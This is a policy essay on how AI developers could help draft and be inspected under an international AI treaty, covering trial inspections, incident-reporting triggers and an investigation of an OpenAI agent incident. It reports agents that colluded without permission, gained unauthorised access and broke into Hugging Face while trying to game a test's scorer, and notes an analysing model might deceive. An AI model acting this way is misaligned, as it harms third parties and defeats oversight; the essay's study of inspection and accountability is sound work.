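*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a phase of trial inspections at the largest data centers only. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring. With checks from the other proposals added, a trial could run as follows:

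1. Governments choose the site, and inspectors from a second country take part.
2. The developer declares its chips and every training run above the threshold in the past 90 days. The cloud company files its own record separately.
3. Inspectors compare the building with its plans, review camera footage and check a random sample of racks.
4. They pick several runs from the computer logs and recalculate the operations from the number of chips, their speed and the running time.
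5. They give one model tasks of their own, read transcripts of its earlier work and interview staff.
6. A separate team of specialists studies everything the inspectors took away and tries to work out the company's secrets.

In some rounds, the host should hide something by agreement, such as an undeclared run. The CSIS experts planned the same approach for drug plants in 2004. Organizers should then record how many hidden items the inspectors found, how many false alarms they raised, how much computing time the host lost and what the separate team learned.

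The results would also show how the threshold affects the inspectors' work. In a cluster of 200,000 chips divided into 1,000 blocks of 200, inspectors might check 60 blocks at random. If the operator has disabled monitoring in 50 blocks, the inspectors have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them. With only ten such blocks, the chance falls to about 46 percent. Those ten blocks contain 2,000 chips, which at the speed given above would need 72 days to reach 10^25 operations and about two years to reach 10^26. Inspectors would probably miss a violation this small, and it matters much more under the lower threshold.

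### Model weights and training methods

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers know best how someone might steal them and which training methods a rival would most like to learn. Inspectors rarely need a copy of the weights, since they can test a model on the developer's own computers. Training methods are harder to keep secret, because inspectors may have to study them to learn why a model misbehaved.

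OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack but limited what they could publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the arrangement in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers read more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises but could publish only 30 raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also removed some quantities and details of how it had trained the main model. METR stated that, apart from the redactions marked in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

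This is a workable form of managed access because the researchers saw more than they could publish. It would be biased if the developer could decide what was secret without having to answer the inspectors' question in another way. Security specialists and government institutes could judge whether a claim of secrecy was plausible. Negotiators could also ask each company which of two records it would rather reveal.

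### Reportable incidents

Developers see failures during training and testing that outsiders would not notice, so they know best how common these failures are. OpenAI's published timeline of the attack shows how much depends on which event triggers a report.

| A report is due when | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| An employee sees an agent reach the internet without permission | Late May |
| Agents gain administrator access to an internal system | 26 June |
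| The company opens a security incident | 5 July |
| Agents break into another company | 11 July |
| The company connects its agents to the break-in | 20 July |

The first trigger would have warned governments about six weeks before the break-in, while the last would have produced a report four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. A developer that preferred late reports could propose words such as "confirmed" or "material harm", or a reporting deadline that starts only when senior managers know. The senior-manager condition would have mattered here, because one OpenAI team saw the early signs in May, but the leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know what those signs meant.

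With early reporting, officials might receive hundreds of reports about harmless shortcuts. Only the developers can say how many reports each wording would produce, and several of them could apply the same definition to their own logs and report the count. Attacked companies, cloud hosts and security firms could report separately. In this case, agents had also broken into a customer's application on another cloud platform, Modal.

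### Checking OpenAI's account

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate the attack. They spent six days on site and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

METR's original agreement with OpenAI was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, where agents exchanged messages without permission. The investigators then took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over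 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts were missing small parts, the data covered a bit over 90 percent. The extra material led METR to revise its report significantly, which is a good reason for inspectors to choose the search rule themselves and to have the right to return.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigation therefore could not confirm when OpenAI's staff first noticed a problem, the fact that matters most for an incident clause. It also did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.

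The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack. They relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the transcripts, some millions of words long. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of this model. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately deceptive, but said the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. An international inspectorate would need analysis tools from outside the company under inspection.

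Both accounts describe agents that cooperated without permission and attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI called looking up solutions online a primary driver, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI also discusses the scorer, so the two explanations are compatible.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access US air-crash investigators have. METR praised OpenAI's openness, but admitted that it had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Legally requiring companies to admit investigators would remove that worry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*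 says METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behavior.

### Are developers too conflicted to advise?

A company whose agents have broken into someone else's systems has legal and commercial reasons to want a narrow definition of an incident and lenient inspections. OpenAI also failed to contain its own agents, so its assurances about what safeguards can do deserve less trust than before.

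The usual argument for involving AI developers in drafting is that nobody else has the facts. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* reports that industry developed nearly 90 percent of the most notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, and that the companies making the decisions are largely beyond public oversight.

The Hugging Face case supports only part of that reply. Without OpenAI's transcripts, nobody could have explained why the agents behaved as they did. But Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI had the records but did not understand them, so outsiders needed the records more than the company's interpretation of them.

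Developers' conflict of interest does less harm when negotiators ask them for information that can be checked, such as chip counts, logs or transcripts, than when they ask for a judgment, such as how dangerous a model must be before a treaty covers it. Excluding developers, as the tobacco treaty's guidelines largely exclude tobacco companies, would also deprive negotiators of those records unless governments first passed laws to compel disclosure. Negotiators could also consult companies with opposing interests. Hugging Face, for example, was the victim of the attack and makes its money from open models, so it has reasons to point out what a closed developer leaves out.

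### From written answers to seats on delegations

A developer could help in several ways, some of which give it much more influence over the text than others.

| Role | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Answering written questions | Governments choose the questions and can compare rivals' answers | Vague answers, or more material than a small delegation can read |
| Joining a technical panel | Specialists test each other's claims | Members may all want the same weak rule |
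| Supplying draft clauses | Saves time and uses workable terms | Later debate starts from the company's choices |
| Lending staff to a government institute or the treaty secretariat | Officials get daily help from people who have trained models | Staff may own shares in their employer and expect to return to it |
| Hosting trial inspections | Evidence that does not rest on the company's word | The host may offer an easy site, or learn how to defeat inspectors |
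| Sitting on a national delegation | Immediate answers while delegates edit the text | The company sees confidential positions and can speak as a country |

Lending staff to governments is the hardest of these roles to judge. A government institute may be unable to hire people who understand large training runs, so an engineer on loan from a developer could write the inspection manual. That engineer should not decide which companies the manual applies to. Governments could require lent staff to disclose their shares and stay out of decisions about their employer, but the staff would still know what they had learned about a rival's data center.

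Developers already supply draft rules in domestic politics. In June 2026 a frontier developer proposed a full legal framework for the US that would write recent state laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology marked up that text in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A treaty secretariat could likewise mark up any clause a company submits and publish the mark-up beside the company's original.

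### Chinese, open-weight and smaller developers

Most of these roles suit a large American company that keeps its models closed. American developers cannot tell negotiators how Chinese companies train their models, and Chinese companies would probably give advice through their own government. Trials would be more convincing if they were run in pairs, one at an American data center and one at a Chinese one. That may be difficult, since China might object to foreign inspectors, as the Soviet Union did. The first Cold War arms control agreements relied on satellites and other remote methods instead.

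Inspectors could check the original training run of an open-weight model as they would any other. But once the weights are public, the developer cannot see what users do with their copies or take the copies back. A clause requiring every developer to be able to shut its models down would in effect ban open weights, which would suit companies that sell closed models. A general exemption for open models would leave a large gap in the agreement's coverage. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put open models about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. In cyber skills they were six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and the leading open model came from Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu.

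Small developers mainly need protection from fixed costs. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's law defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and a state agency must review the definitions every year. Such a revenue test spares small companies, but it would also spare a well-funded laboratory that trained a powerful model before selling anything.

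Companies that only adapt other developers' models also have a stake in how a treaty counts models. If it counted every adapted version separately, it could impose a frontier developer's duties on a company that had done a tiny fraction of the training. Epoch AI, by contrast, counts the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because the developer made R1 by further training V3.
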